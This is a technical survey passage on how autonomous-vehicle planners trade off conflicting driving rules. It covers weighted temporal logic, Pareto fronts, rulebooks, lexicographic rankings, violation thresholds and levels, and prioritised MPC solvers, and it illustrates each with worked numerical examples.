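Plan 1 hits something and plan 2 doesn't, but both methods select plan 1 because it has the higher WSTL score and the lower weighted sum. The original, normalised version of WSTL also selects plan 1, with a score of about −0.09 against −0.18 for plan 2.

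A designer could fix this pair of plans by raising the collision weight above 20. With a weight of 100, however, an overlap of 1 centimetre scores −1 and beats the 2-metre lane departure again. Any fixed weight fails in this way if collision costs can be arbitrarily small and lane costs cannot. (Weights can reproduce a strict ranking when the costs come in a limited number of steps.)

Plans 1 and 3 show that WSTL also inherits the masking problem of the minimum. Once the collision term is −1, a lane violation smaller than 1 doesn't change the score, so Plan 3 isn't penalised for leaving the lane by 0.9 metres for no benefit. Raising the collision weight makes this worse. At a weight of 100, the same collision scores −10 and masks every lane departure of less than 10 metres, so if a car can't avoid a slight impact, leaving the road may not lower its score.

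Mehdipour and colleagues also define an averaging version of WSTL that adds up the weighted violations, which avoids the masking. They test it on a car that must reach a goal on a partly blocked road. In one plan the car drives through the blocked area, and in the other it leaves the lane. Each plan scores −0.25 on the rule it breaks, so equal weights give a tie, and any extra weight on avoiding the blocked area makes leaving the lane the better plan. Any extra weight is enough because the two violations are the same size. With a weight of 2 on avoiding the blocked area and 1 on staying in the lane, a lane violation more than twice as large as the other violation would reverse the order.

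### Counting how much of the specification a plan keeps

The problem in the collision example comes from comparing the sizes of violations of different rules. One response is partial satisfaction, which Cardona Calderon developed with Cristian-Ioan Vasile and which scores the rules a plan keeps instead. The planner first maximises the weighted fraction of the specification that a plan satisfies, then makes the satisfied parts as robust as possible.

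For rules joined by "and", the fraction is

$$z = \frac{\sum_i p_i z_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the fraction of rule $i$ that the plan satisfies. If each rule in the example counts as either kept or broken, the colliding plan 1 gets 1/11 and plan 2 gets 10/11. Plan 2 wins however far it leaves the lane.

But the standard version of "always" gives partial credit for each moment the condition holds. Suppose a plan has 20 samples and collides at one of them. It scores 0.95 on the collision rule and 1 on the lane rule, for a total of 10.5/11. A plan that never collides but stays outside its lane throughout scores only 10/11. The colliding plan again scores higher, this time because its collision is brief.

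Cardona Calderon's extended logic, WSTL+, has all-or-nothing operators that can prevent this. If a designer uses one for collision avoidance, the controller gets no credit for avoiding collisions only part of the time. The designer then has to decide which rules to treat this way, which is close to dividing them into hard and soft constraints.

### Compromises that no weights can select

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other available plan is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one. The violation scores of all such plans form the Pareto front. Choosing any other plan is wasteful, because some available plan would reduce at least one violation without making any other worse.

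*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that, with positive weights, the plan with the lowest weighted sum is always Pareto optimal. But weights can select every Pareto optimal plan only under a convexity condition, which roughly means that the front must bulge towards the point where all the costs are zero. If the front has a dent, no weights can select the plans inside it, which *ParetoChat* (2026) calls "unsupported" points.

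Here is an invented example with a car behind a broken-down vehicle:

| Plan | Metres over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the lane clears | 0 | 10 |
| Squeeze past slowly | 1.2 | 6 |
| Pull out fully | 2 | 0 |

All three plans are Pareto optimal. Squeezing past is a reasonable compromise, and it is the only plan that suits a designer who wants at most 1.5 metres over the line and at most 7 seconds of delay. But the average of the other two plans is 1 metre and 5 seconds, which is better on both counts. The car can't drive that average, but whatever the weights are, either waiting or pulling out fully has a lower weighted sum than squeezing past. The car waits if a metre over the line counts for more than 5 seconds of delay and pulls out fully if it counts for less, so a tiny change in the weights near that point switches it from one extreme to the other.

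*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) reports that weighted sums generally tend to produce extreme solutions, and advises caution when the shape of the front is not known beforehand. Driving seems likely to produce dents in the front, because a car often has to choose between distinct manoeuvres such as waiting or overtaking.

Researchers have disagreed about how much non-convexity matters in practice. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) reports that Mitchell and Sastry, who used weighted sums for path planning, acknowledged that the method could miss a feasible path but had no trouble with non-convexity in their experiments. But the 2009 paper also notes that the Pareto front is often discontinuous in such problems, and finds non-convex regions in a test problem from earlier work.

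Minimising the largest weighted cost, instead of the sum, can select good compromises in the dent that the sum can't. This is the weighted Chebyshev method, and the minimum in WSTL does the same thing when a plan breaks at least one rule. If a metre counts for 5 seconds, the largest weighted costs of the three plans are 10, 6 and 10, so the car squeezes past. But the method may also return plans that aren't Pareto optimal, as *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) notes. Plan 3 in the collision example is one of these, since it ties with plan 1 despite an unnecessary lane departure.

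### Why weights that work in one scene fail in another

Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly scenario-dependent. This is because a weight fixes how much of one violation counts the same as a given amount of another, while the scene determines how large each violation has to be.

Suppose a designer measures a collision by its deepest overlap in metres and a lane departure by metres over the line multiplied by seconds, with weights again of 10 and 1. A parked car sticks out so far that staying in the lane would mean an overlap of 0.3 metres, for a penalty of 3. Going around it takes 4 seconds at half a metre over the line, for a penalty of 2, so the controller goes around. The weights look fine in testing. Then the car meets a row of parked cars that takes 10 seconds to pass. Going around the row has a penalty of 5, but scraping along it still has a penalty of 3, so the controller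 hits the parked cars.

The right weight also depends on how many rules apply. If every violation has size 1, eleven minor violations with a weight of 1 outweigh a collision with a weight of 10. A weight that is high enough on an empty road, where few rules apply, may therefore be too low at a busy intersection. Raising it helps only until the controller faces more cars or more rules. Halder and colleagues consider this tuning effort the key drawback of weighting methods.

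### Which orders can weights produce?

A designer may want a ranking of trajectories that no weights can produce. Karagulle and colleagues studied this limit for WSTL in 2026. They call a formula rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if, for every possible ranking of the set without ties, some choice of weights produces that ranking. The formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

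Weights can't rank a trajectory that violates the formula above one that satisfies it, so a set containing both kinds is never rank-realizable (some rankings are impossible whatever the weights). With two of each, at most 4 of the 24 rankings are possible. It is harder to determine which rankings weights can produce when all the trajectories satisfy the formula.

Karagulle and colleagues report an example in which weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings of four signals. The rule is "$x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$", and the score is $\min(w_1 x, w_2 y)$. Each signal has a single pair of values $(x, y)$, and the four pairs are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8).

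The number is so low because only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and as that ratio rises from zero, each pair of signals changes places at most once. Four signals make six pairs, so there can be at most seven rankings. The values printed in the paper give six, because two pairs change places at the same ratio. Changing one of the signals slightly gives the seventh. The rankings that no weights can produce include those with the two lopsided signals, (8, 1/8) and (1/8, 8), in the top two places.

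The rule "$\varphi$ or $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ is the original rule, means exactly the same thing, but it has more places to put weights. Its score is

$$\max\big(w_1 \min(w_3 x, w_4 y),\ w_2 \min(w_5 x, w_6 y)\big),$$

and it can produce all 24 rankings, because a suitable choice of weights lets the designer adjust each signal's score separately. Writing "$\varphi$ and $\varphi$" also adds weights but doesn't help, since a minimum of minimums is still just a minimum. For the rule "$x \ge 0$ or $y \ge 0$", the situation is reversed. Adding a copy with "and" raises the capacity that the researchers could establish from 2 to 4, while adding one with "or" leaves it at 2. Two engineers can therefore write the same safety rule in equivalent ways and end up with different sets of preferences that their weights can express.

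Karagulle and colleagues also tested a navigation task in which a robot had to visit one of two regions, then reach a third, while avoiding an unsafe area and staying within bounds. They generated twelve trajectories that did this and checked whether the weights could rank them in every order. The check failed, probably because several trajectories were nearly identical. But passing the check is sufficient, not necessary, for rank-realizability, so the weights may still be able to produce every ranking.

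The same formula has a rank-capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the researchers' solver finished within an hour. The 45 signals don't have to obey the robot's dynamics, so the number of real trajectories that the formula can rank freely may be smaller.

A planner carries out only the best plan, so it doesn't need every ranking to be possible. In the four-signal example, each signal comes first under some weights, even though most full rankings are impossible. These limits matter more to someone trying to learn weights from a long list of human comparisons.

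### The case for weights

Weights remain popular partly because they are easy to use. They combine many objectives into one number, which any ordinary optimisation solver can minimise. Mehdipour and colleagues found that adding weights to a formula didn't increase the computing time. In their robot example, the planner took about 1.2 seconds on a laptop, and swapping weights of 2 and 1 sent the robot to a different region.

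Weights also help a designer explore a problem before settling on priorities. According to *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), solving a problem repeatedly with different weights usually gives at least a rough picture of the Pareto front with little computation, despite the dents in the front. The designer can then see how much delay each extra metre of lane departure would save.

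The best argument for weights is that they allow a small loss on an important rule in exchange for a large gain elsewhere. Halder and colleagues, who favour strict rankings, give an example of why this can be desirable. One plan has penalties of 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the less important one. Another has penalties of 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking chooses the first plan because its penalty on the more important rule is 0.001 lower. Weights of 10 and 1 give totals of 130.05 and 32.06, which favour the second plan. Weighting favours that plan as long as the more important rule has less than 98,000 times the weight of the other.

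## What does a strict ranking of rules commit a controller to?

Under a strict ranking, the designer lists the rules in order of importance, and the controller compares two plans on the most important rule first. It moves on to the next rule only if the plans tie. Mathematicians call this lexicographic comparison, because a dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. A plan that does worse on a higher rule therefore cannot make up for it by doing better on lower ones.

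Let $c_1(y), \dots, c_N(y)$ be the violation costs of plan $y$, with the most important rule first. Plan $y$ is better than plan $y'$ if there is a rule $i$ for which

$$c_j(y) = c_j(y') \ \text{ for all } j < i \quad\text{and}\quad c_i(y) < c_i(y').$$

If all the costs are equal, the plans tie.

Halder and colleagues apply this to the five trajectories in the broken-down vehicle example. They first round each cost to a whole-number level, from 0 to 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for progress and 0 to 3 for lane keeping. From best to worst, the trajectories are:

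| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes, gets furthest, and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The collision rule eliminates the trajectory that hits the vehicle, although that trajectory makes more progress than waiting and never leaves the lane. The progress rule then eliminates waiting. The three passing trajectories tie on progress, so the lane-keeping rule selects the one that returns to the lane.

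Waiting keeps the lane rule perfectly but loses even to the trajectory with the worst possible lane level. It would still lose if its progress level were 2 instead of 5. We can infer little about the designer's ranking from this scene, because three of the six possible orders of these rules produce the same winner, and two of those three put progress above collision avoidance.

### Rulebooks

A designer may not want to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues therefore define a rulebook as a set of rules with a priority relation that can leave some pairs unranked. Each rule is a function that gives every outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

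They advise designers to think about what the car should do once it has to break a rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess, so that a car that has to speed still has a reason to limit the violation. If any speeding scored 1, the car would have no such reason. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

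The priority relation is a preorder. This means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each way two rules can relate:

- One rule ranks higher, as collision avoidance does over the correct use of turn signals.
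- The rules rank equally, such as staying in the drivable area and respecting the lane direction.
- The rules are unranked, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule $r$ on which $x$ does worse ($r(x) > r(y)$), there is a higher-priority rule $r'$ on which $x$ does better ($r'(x) < r'(y)$). If the rules form a single strict ranking, this condition reduces to lexicographic comparison.

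When two rules are equal or unranked relative to each other, the controller cannot justify breaking one by keeping the other. Equal rules rank the same against every other rule, and the designer may merge them into one, for example by adding up their violations with positive weights. The designer still has to decide how unranked rules compare.

Preferences defined this way can't be circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if an alternative beats an optimal trajectory on one rule, it must do worse on another rule that isn't lower in priority. An engineer can therefore always name the rule that justified the controller's choice.

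### Plans that a rulebook leaves unranked

Censi and colleagues describe a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Passes within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| Passes across the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
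| Passes across the boundary, with a longer detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against being blocked comes first and path length comes last. Lane keeping and obstacle clearance come between them and are not ranked against each other. Every way of passing ranks above stopping, and the shorter detour ranks above the longer one.

Passing within the lane is neither better nor worse than passing across the boundary. The first does worse on clearance and the second does worse on lane keeping, and they score the same on the only rule ranked above either of these. The path within the lane is shorter, but that doesn't help because length ranks below both rules. The two plans aren't tied, because tied plans have the same score on every rule.

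Halder and colleagues consider such cases a drawback because the planner still has to choose. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some priorities unset, so that a shared rulebook can fix a few and each manufacturer can decide the rest.

### Filling in the missing priorities

A planner that needs a full ranking can get one by refinement, which adds priorities without contradicting the existing ones. Censi and colleagues tested two rankings with the planner for their self-driving Renault Zoe, in a scene with a stationary vehicle. The planned path passed the vehicle within the lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed.

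"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" allows three changes to a rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. It proves that each change preserves every preference the rulebook already expressed. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn existing preferences. This matters because rulebooks grow: the production code described in the paper had about 15 rules, and the paper estimates that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

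*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes that a plan that is optimal after a rulebook is refined into a full ranking was already optimal in the original rulebook. But a plan that is optimal in the original may not be optimal after refinement. The car in the earlier example can wait 10 seconds, pull out 2 metres over the line with no delay, or squeeze past with 1.2 metres over the line and 6 seconds of delay. If lane keeping and delay are unranked, all three plans are optimal. If lane keeping comes first, the car waits, and if delay comes first, it pulls out fully. Neither ranking selects squeezing past, and no weighted sum does either.

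Merging the two rules in another way can select squeezing past. Censi and colleagues permit any merging function that increases strictly with each violation, such as the sum of squares. If a metre counts as 5 seconds, the sum of the squared violations is 100 for waiting, 100 for pulling out and 72 for squeezing past.

Taking the larger of two violations doesn't meet that condition. Wongpiromsarn combines the rules for the vehicles in front and behind this way in a highway-merging simulation. A plan that breaks only the front rule, by 1, then ties with a plan that breaks both rules by 1, and the plan that breaks both could win on a less important rule such as comfort. The guarantee about refinement doesn't cover combining rules this way.

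### A thousandth on the top rule

A strict ranking chooses a plan with penalties (3.005, 100) over one with penalties (3.006, 2) because its first penalty is 0.001 lower, and it would do the same if the 100 were a million. The error in the estimate of the car's position is usually larger than that difference.

This problem rarely appears in ordinary driving. Every plan that keeps the top rule has a cost of exactly zero on that rule, so these plans tie and the lower rules decide between them. But when no plan can keep the top rule, the plans' costs on it vary continuously and exact ties are very rare. The lower rules then almost never affect the choice, even though these are the situations the designer wrote the ranking for.

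Ignoring small differences seems an obvious repair, but it has to be done carefully. Suppose the controller treats two costs on the top rule as tied if they differ by less than 0.0015, and compares these plans:

- A costs (3.000, 3).
- B costs (3.001, 2).
- C costs (3.002, 1).

Plan B beats plan A, and plan C beats plan B, because each pair ties on the top rule and the lower rule decides. But A beats C, because their costs on the top rule differ by 0.002, which is too much to count as a tie. The controller therefore has no best plan, and its choice may depend on the order in which it compares them.

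### Why no single score can represent the ranking

Most solvers minimise a single number, but a strict ranking of rules can't always be turned into one. The previous section showed that fixed weights fail when costs can be arbitrarily small. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) cites a proof that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order on two or more continuous costs.

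Suppose, as in the standard argument, that a score $s$ did represent the order, with lower scores for better plans. For every amount $a$ by which a plan can violate the top rule, the pair $(a, 0)$ is better than $(a, 1)$, so there is a gap between $s(a, 0)$ and $s(a, 1)$. If $a$ is less than $a'$, then $(a, 1)$ is better than $(a', 0)$, so the gap for $a$ lies entirely below the gap for $a'$. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one. But there are more real numbers $a$ than there are fractions, so the score can't exist.

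Penlington and colleagues approximate the ranking with a weighted sum. For $N$ rules numbered from 0, with 0 the most important, it is

$$f(x, \lambda) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{N-i}\, r_i(x).$$

For any two plans that the ranking separates, a large enough $\lambda$ puts them in the right order, but no single $\lambda$ works for every pair. The plans (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2) need a $\lambda$ above 98,000. If their top costs differed by only a millionth, they would need a $\lambda$ above 98 million.

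Penlington and colleagues argue that the impossibility has no practical effect, because a score exists whenever the number of distinct cost combinations is countable, as it is on a computer that stores numbers with limited precision. That is right in principle, but the scores may be unwieldy. Twelve rules with 64-bit costs could need a 768-bit score to distinguish every combination of costs.

### Acceptable thresholds

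One reply to oversensitivity is to decide how much violation is acceptable and compare only the excess. If $q_i$ is a plan's violation of rule $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the acceptable amount, the controller compares

$$e_i = \max(q_i - \gamma_i,\ 0).$$

In Wongpiromsarn's simulation, $q_i$ is a measure of risk, since the other drivers' reactions are uncertain. A car merges between two others, and its rules cover collision, how hard the car behind has to brake, the time gaps to both cars, and comfort, in that order of priority. Braking of up to 2.75 metres per second squared by the car behind is acceptable. The starting plan exceeded this threshold by 0.28 and the comfort limit by 0.6. The planner found plans within the braking threshold, did not rank them higher for requiring even less braking, and was therefore able to reduce the comfort excess to 0.40.

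Thresholds also allow some compromises. If up to 1.5 metres over the line and up to 7 seconds of delay are acceptable, squeezing past exceeds neither threshold, so it wins under both rankings.

But a threshold can change a rule a great deal. The merging simulation has a three-second rule for time gaps, with an acceptable shortfall of two seconds, so a gap of about one second counts as fully acceptable. Someone who read only the names and order of the rules would not expect that.

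Thresholds also don't help once every plan exceeds them. With a threshold of 1 on the top rule, costs of 3.005 and 3.006 become 2.005 and 2.006, so the controller still chooses between the plans based on a difference of 0.001. Wongpiromsarn notes that in this case minimising the excess is the same as minimising the original risk.

### Coarse levels of violation

Halder and colleagues instead sort the costs of each rule into levels. They reason that driving 0.5 or 1 km/h over the limit is practically the same, while 10 km/h over is much worse. Level 0 means no violation, and each higher level covers an interval of costs, with no upper limit on the last. Since a plan's level doesn't depend on what it is compared with, no cycles arise.

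To see how rounding affects the ranking, take two plans, one better than the other on the exact costs, and find the first rule on which their costs differ. If the costs fall in different levels, the better plan has the lower level and stays ahead. If they fall in the same level, the difference disappears and the lower rules decide. They may favour the same plan, leave a tie, or reverse the order. All three outcomes are possible with levels one unit wide:

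| Exact costs, better plan | Exact costs, worse plan | Levels | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | (2.3, 0.1) | (2, 1) and (3, 1) | preserved |
| (1.2, 0.5) | (1.7, 0.8) | (2, 1) and (2, 1) | relaxed to a tie |
| (1.2, 2.5) | (1.7, 0.8) | (2, 3) and (2, 1) | inverted |

Rounding is sometimes meant to reverse the order of two plans. If first costs of 3.005 and 3.006 fall in the same level, the plan with the much lower second cost wins. The broken-down vehicle example also depends on this. The trajectory that gets furthest and never returns has the lowest exact progress cost, so it would win without rounding. The sensible manoeuvre comes first only because the progress level is wide enough to include both costs.

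Levels also allow a planner to combine the rules into a single score. In that example, Halder and colleagues multiply the collision level by 32 and the progress level by 4, then add the lane level. The five trajectories score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, in the same order as before. The order holds because progress and lane keeping together add at most 31, even at the highest values their binary digits allow, while a collision level of 1 adds 32. The larger driving experiment has two rules with one violation level each and ten rules with 31 each, so its score needs only 52 bits. A planner can then use an ordinary solver to search for the lowest score.

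The objection that no score exists therefore fails once the costs come in levels. Oversensitivity remains, but only at the boundaries between levels. If a boundary lies at 5 km/h over the limit, 4.99 and 5.01 fall in different levels, while 5.01 and 9.99 may fall in the same one. Level 0 covers only exact compliance, so even the smallest violation counts as worse than none. Setting a threshold for acceptable violations would remove this sensitivity near zero, so it makes sense to use thresholds and levels together.

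To find out how many levels per rule are enough, Halder and colleagues tested a simple system with eight ranked rules, each applying to one time step. In one scenario with five levels per rule, the controller using the rounded ranking broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to keep the third. The worst-case extra violation averaged 0.9 per rule, on a scale where the last level began at 10. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the extra violation fell as the number of levels grew.

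In that test, success means staying close to the exact ranking. But under the exact ranking, a difference of a thousandth can determine the choice, and very fine levels bring that behaviour back. The experiment shows that rounding need not distort the ranking much. It doesn't show how wide a level should be, which depends on which differences matter on the road.

Levels can be too coarse as well. In the driving experiment, the collision rule has only one violation level, so a gentle contact and a fatal crash count the same. If a crash is unavoidable, the rule gives the car no reason to brake first. Censi and colleagues' kinetic-energy rule would give it one. Halder and colleagues mention that other levels could be chosen.

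### Minor breaches never add up

Even with thresholds or levels, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more important one. In Halder and colleagues' twelve-rule score, a collision adds $2^{50}$ points, one more than breaking all ten lower rules at their worst levels. A car using this score would speed, block an ambulance, leave its lane and ignore priority at an intersection to avoid touching a parked car.

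This is also the main attraction of a strict ranking. Under a weighted sum, enough minor violations can justify a collision. Penlington and colleagues call avoiding a collision incomparably more important than avoiding a lane violation, and few would disagree when the collision is with a person. The claim is much harder to defend for neighbouring rules in a long list. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, so either obeying the limit or matching the traffic may raise the risk of an accident. A strict ranking of those two rules always gives the same one priority, whatever the speeds are.

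Designers can let breaches accumulate by grouping rules at equal rank and summing the breaches within each group. This brings back weights that depend on the scene within a group, but the ranking between groups stays absolute.

A strict ranking can commit a car to a faster collision, as an experiment by Censi and colleagues shows. Their planner is driving a car at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. When all collisions count alike, the car swerves into the other lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there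 at a higher speed. It would do so however large the difference in speed was.

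## How does a controller find the least bad action in time?

A ranking of rules determines which of two plans is better, but a controller has to quickly find the best of infinitely many. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. Engineers can solve a series of optimisation problems, one for each rule, or combine the whole ranking into a single score and solve one problem. They can also let a learned controller propose an action and correct only that action.

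### One rule at a time

The sequential method, also called preemptive optimisation, starts with the most important rule and finds the smallest violation that any plan can achieve. It then fixes that value as a constraint and minimises the violation of the second rule among the plans that remain. For $N$ rules, it solves

$$c_i^* = \min_{y}\ c_i(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(y) \le c_j^* \ \text{ for all } j < i,$$

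first for $i = 1$, then for $i = 2$, and so on up to $N$. Here $y$ is a plan that the machine can physically carry out, and $c_i(y)$ is its violation cost for rule $i$. In the broken-down vehicle example, the three solves return a collision level of 0, a progress level of 1 and a lane-keeping level of 1, which leaves only the trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane.

This method needs no weights, and each solve works in the units of a single rule. It also gives engineers $c_i^*$, the smallest violation of each rule $i$ possible without doing worse on a more important rule.

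The drawback is that this method needs one solve per rule, and each solve has more constraints than the last. Halder and colleagues ran it on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with their twelve driving rules. It took 4.9 seconds on average, about thirteen times as long as the 0.38 seconds their own single-score planner took. Where both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good.

The sequential method also failed to find any plan in 51.3% of the scenarios, but these failures came from combining it with a particular solver and don't show how often sequential optimisation fails in general. Halder and colleagues used a solver that tries out random plans, and they enforced the constraints from earlier solves by discarding every plan that broke them, which often left none. The plan from the previous solve always meets those constraints, so a version that kept it as a candidate would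 always return a plan.

### Priorities in model predictive control

Engineers worked on this problem long before self-driving cars, mostly for model predictive control (MPC), where the controller replans at every step. Arnström and Garofalo trace several early approaches, including one from 1999 in which Tyler and Morari expressed the priorities among constraints in propositional logic. The controller then has to solve a mixed-integer problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for a constraint it keeps and 0 for one it gives up. Twenty of these 0-or-1 variables have about a million combinations, and although good solvers skip most of them, the worst case can take far too long.

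Another approach is to soften the constraints and penalise violations, and the shape of the penalty matters. Suppose a car has a target speed of 15 metres per second where the limit is 13, and its ordinary cost is $(v - 15)^2$, where $v$ is its speed. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the excess speed, a $\rho$ of 3 gives a speed of 13.5, while any $\rho$ of 4 or more gives exactly 13. This is the threshold effect from the first section, and engineers call such a penalty exact. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the square of the excess, the car exceeds the limit by $2/(1+\rho)$, which is a third of a metre per second when $\rho$ is 5 and never reaches zero, however large $\rho$ is.

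The threshold is the rate at which the ordinary cost would fall if the limit were slightly higher (the constraint's Lagrange multiplier). It therefore depends on the situation: if the car's target speed were 20 metres per second, the threshold would be 14 instead of 4. Kerrigan and Maciejowski applied the theory of exact penalties to MPC in 2000 and gave a way to compute a large enough weight.

Linear penalties can also impose priorities. Suppose one rule, with a weight of 10, requires a speed of at most 13, and another, with a weight of 5, requires at least 14. Under linear penalties the car drives at 13 and keeps the more important rule, whereas under squared penalties it drives at about 13.3 and breaks both. Halder and colleagues note that when the costs and constraints are all linear, some finite set of weights reproduces the whole ranking. Most driving rules aren't linear, so this result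 doesn't apply to them.

Vada and co-authors published a two-step method in 2001. The controller first solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear terms, to find the best amount to loosen each constraint. It then solves the ordinary control problem with the loosened constraints. In 2002, Kerrigan and Maciejowski used lexicographic optimisation to handle both prioritised constraints and prioritised objectives. Arnström and Garofalo argue that all these methods indirectly use the same operation, which they define.

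### The prioritised intersection

When a controller must satisfy two constraints, it looks for actions in the intersection of two sets, $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$. An ordinary intersection treats the two sets alike and may be empty. Arnström and Garofalo replace it with the prioritised intersection, which contains the points of the more important set that violate the less important one least:

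$$\mathcal{Z}_1 \triangleleft \mathcal{Z}_2 = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_1} V_{\mathcal{Z}_2}(z).$$

The violation function $V_{\mathcal{Z}_2}$ is zero inside $\mathcal{Z}_2$ and positive outside it. The prioritised intersection has three properties:

1. It always lies inside $\mathcal{Z}_1$, so the controller never gives up the more important constraint for the sake of the other.
2. If the two sets overlap, it equals the ordinary intersection, so the priorities have no effect when there is no conflict.
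3. It is empty only if $\mathcal{Z}_1$ is empty.

The third property requires that a smallest violation exists, which is always true for the linear constraints in Arnström and Garofalo's solver. The choice of top level also matters, because the controller can still end up with no action if the constraints in $\mathcal{Z}_1$ can conflict with each other. Their driving test avoids this because its top level contains only the steering limit.

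To compute the prioritised intersection, suppose $\mathcal{Z}_2$ is the set where $g(z) \le 0$. The controller introduces a slack $\epsilon$ for each constraint in the set and solves

$$\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_1,\ \epsilon}\ \|\Lambda\epsilon\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(z) \le \epsilon.$$

With the optimal slack $\epsilon^*$, the result is

$$\mathcal{Z}_1 \triangleleft \mathcal{Z}_2 = \mathcal{Z}_1 \cap \{z : g(z) \le \epsilon^*\}.$$

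The controller leaves the more important constraints unchanged and loosens the limits of the others only as much as needed. Designers can still weight constraints on the same level of importance, using the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$.

For example, suppose a car must drive at 10 metres per second or less to be able to stop for an obstacle, and at 12 or more to keep up with traffic. If stopping matters more, the smallest shortfall on the second rule is 2, so $\epsilon^* = 2$. The second rule becomes "at least 10", and the only permitted speed is 10. If keeping up with traffic mattered more, the only permitted speed would be 12. If the second rule required only 8 metres per second, there would be no conflict, and the car could choose any speed from 8 to 10, whichever rule mattered more.

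With more than two levels, the controller intersects the result for the first two with the third in the same way, and continues down the list. When all the constraints are linear, each step is a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. Solvers for these are fast and reliable.

In their implementation, Arnström and Garofalo add a small term, $\rho^2\|z\|^2$, so that each quadratic program has a unique solution. They state that a sufficiently small term doesn't change the slacks, but this isn't generally true when the slacks are squared. If the only rule is $z \ge 1$, the solver returns $z = 1/(1+\rho^2)$ and breaks the rule even though it could have kept it. The error is about $\rho^2$, so it is harmless if $\rho$ is small.

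Their solver extends an existing one called DAQP. It starts with a guess about which constraints will hold exactly at their limits, solves a system of linear equations based on that guess, and revises the guess until the solution is optimal. Each later level starts from the previous level's final guess, which saves many steps. DAQP also calculates the slacks without adding them to the problem as extra variables.

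Arnström and Garofalo first tested DAQP on random problems with 50 variables and ten priority levels, each with 1 to 20 constraints. They generated 1,000 problems for each of several mixtures of equality and inequality constraints. DAQP was faster than lexls and NIPM, two leading solvers for such hierarchies, and its advantage grew with the share of inequalities. Most safety limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance, are inequalities.

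In the second test, the six-level driving task, a controller steered a car at constant speed past three obstacles whose constraints conflicted. It planned 30 steps of 10 milliseconds each. Changing the order of the obstacles changed the path, and the controller violated the lower-ranked obstacle constraints where necessary. It computed the prioritised intersection and chose a steering angle within the 10 milliseconds before the next step. According to Arnström and Garofalo, lexls and NIPM would have missed that deadline. The solve time rose with the number of conflicts, so a designer has to measure it in the worst situations.

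This speed depends on the constraints being linear. In the test, each obstacle limits the car to one range of sideways positions for a period. On a real road, a car can often pass an obstacle on either side, so the permitted positions form two separate ranges. Another component must then choose a side before this method can start, and that choice may determine which rules the car breaks.

### Turning the ranking into a reward

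*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) turns the ranking into a single reward, so that a planner can use standard gradient-based methods. The method first ranks trajectories by which rules they keep. With three rules there are eight ranks. A trajectory that keeps all three has rank 1, one that keeps only the first two has rank 2, one that keeps only the first and third has rank 3, and so on down to rank 8 for one that breaks all three.

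A planner that tried each combination in turn might have to solve $2^N$ problems for $N$ rules. (It could do better by going down the list and keeping each rule that is compatible with those it has already kept, which takes only $N$ checks.) Veer and colleagues avoid this search with the reward

$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right).$$

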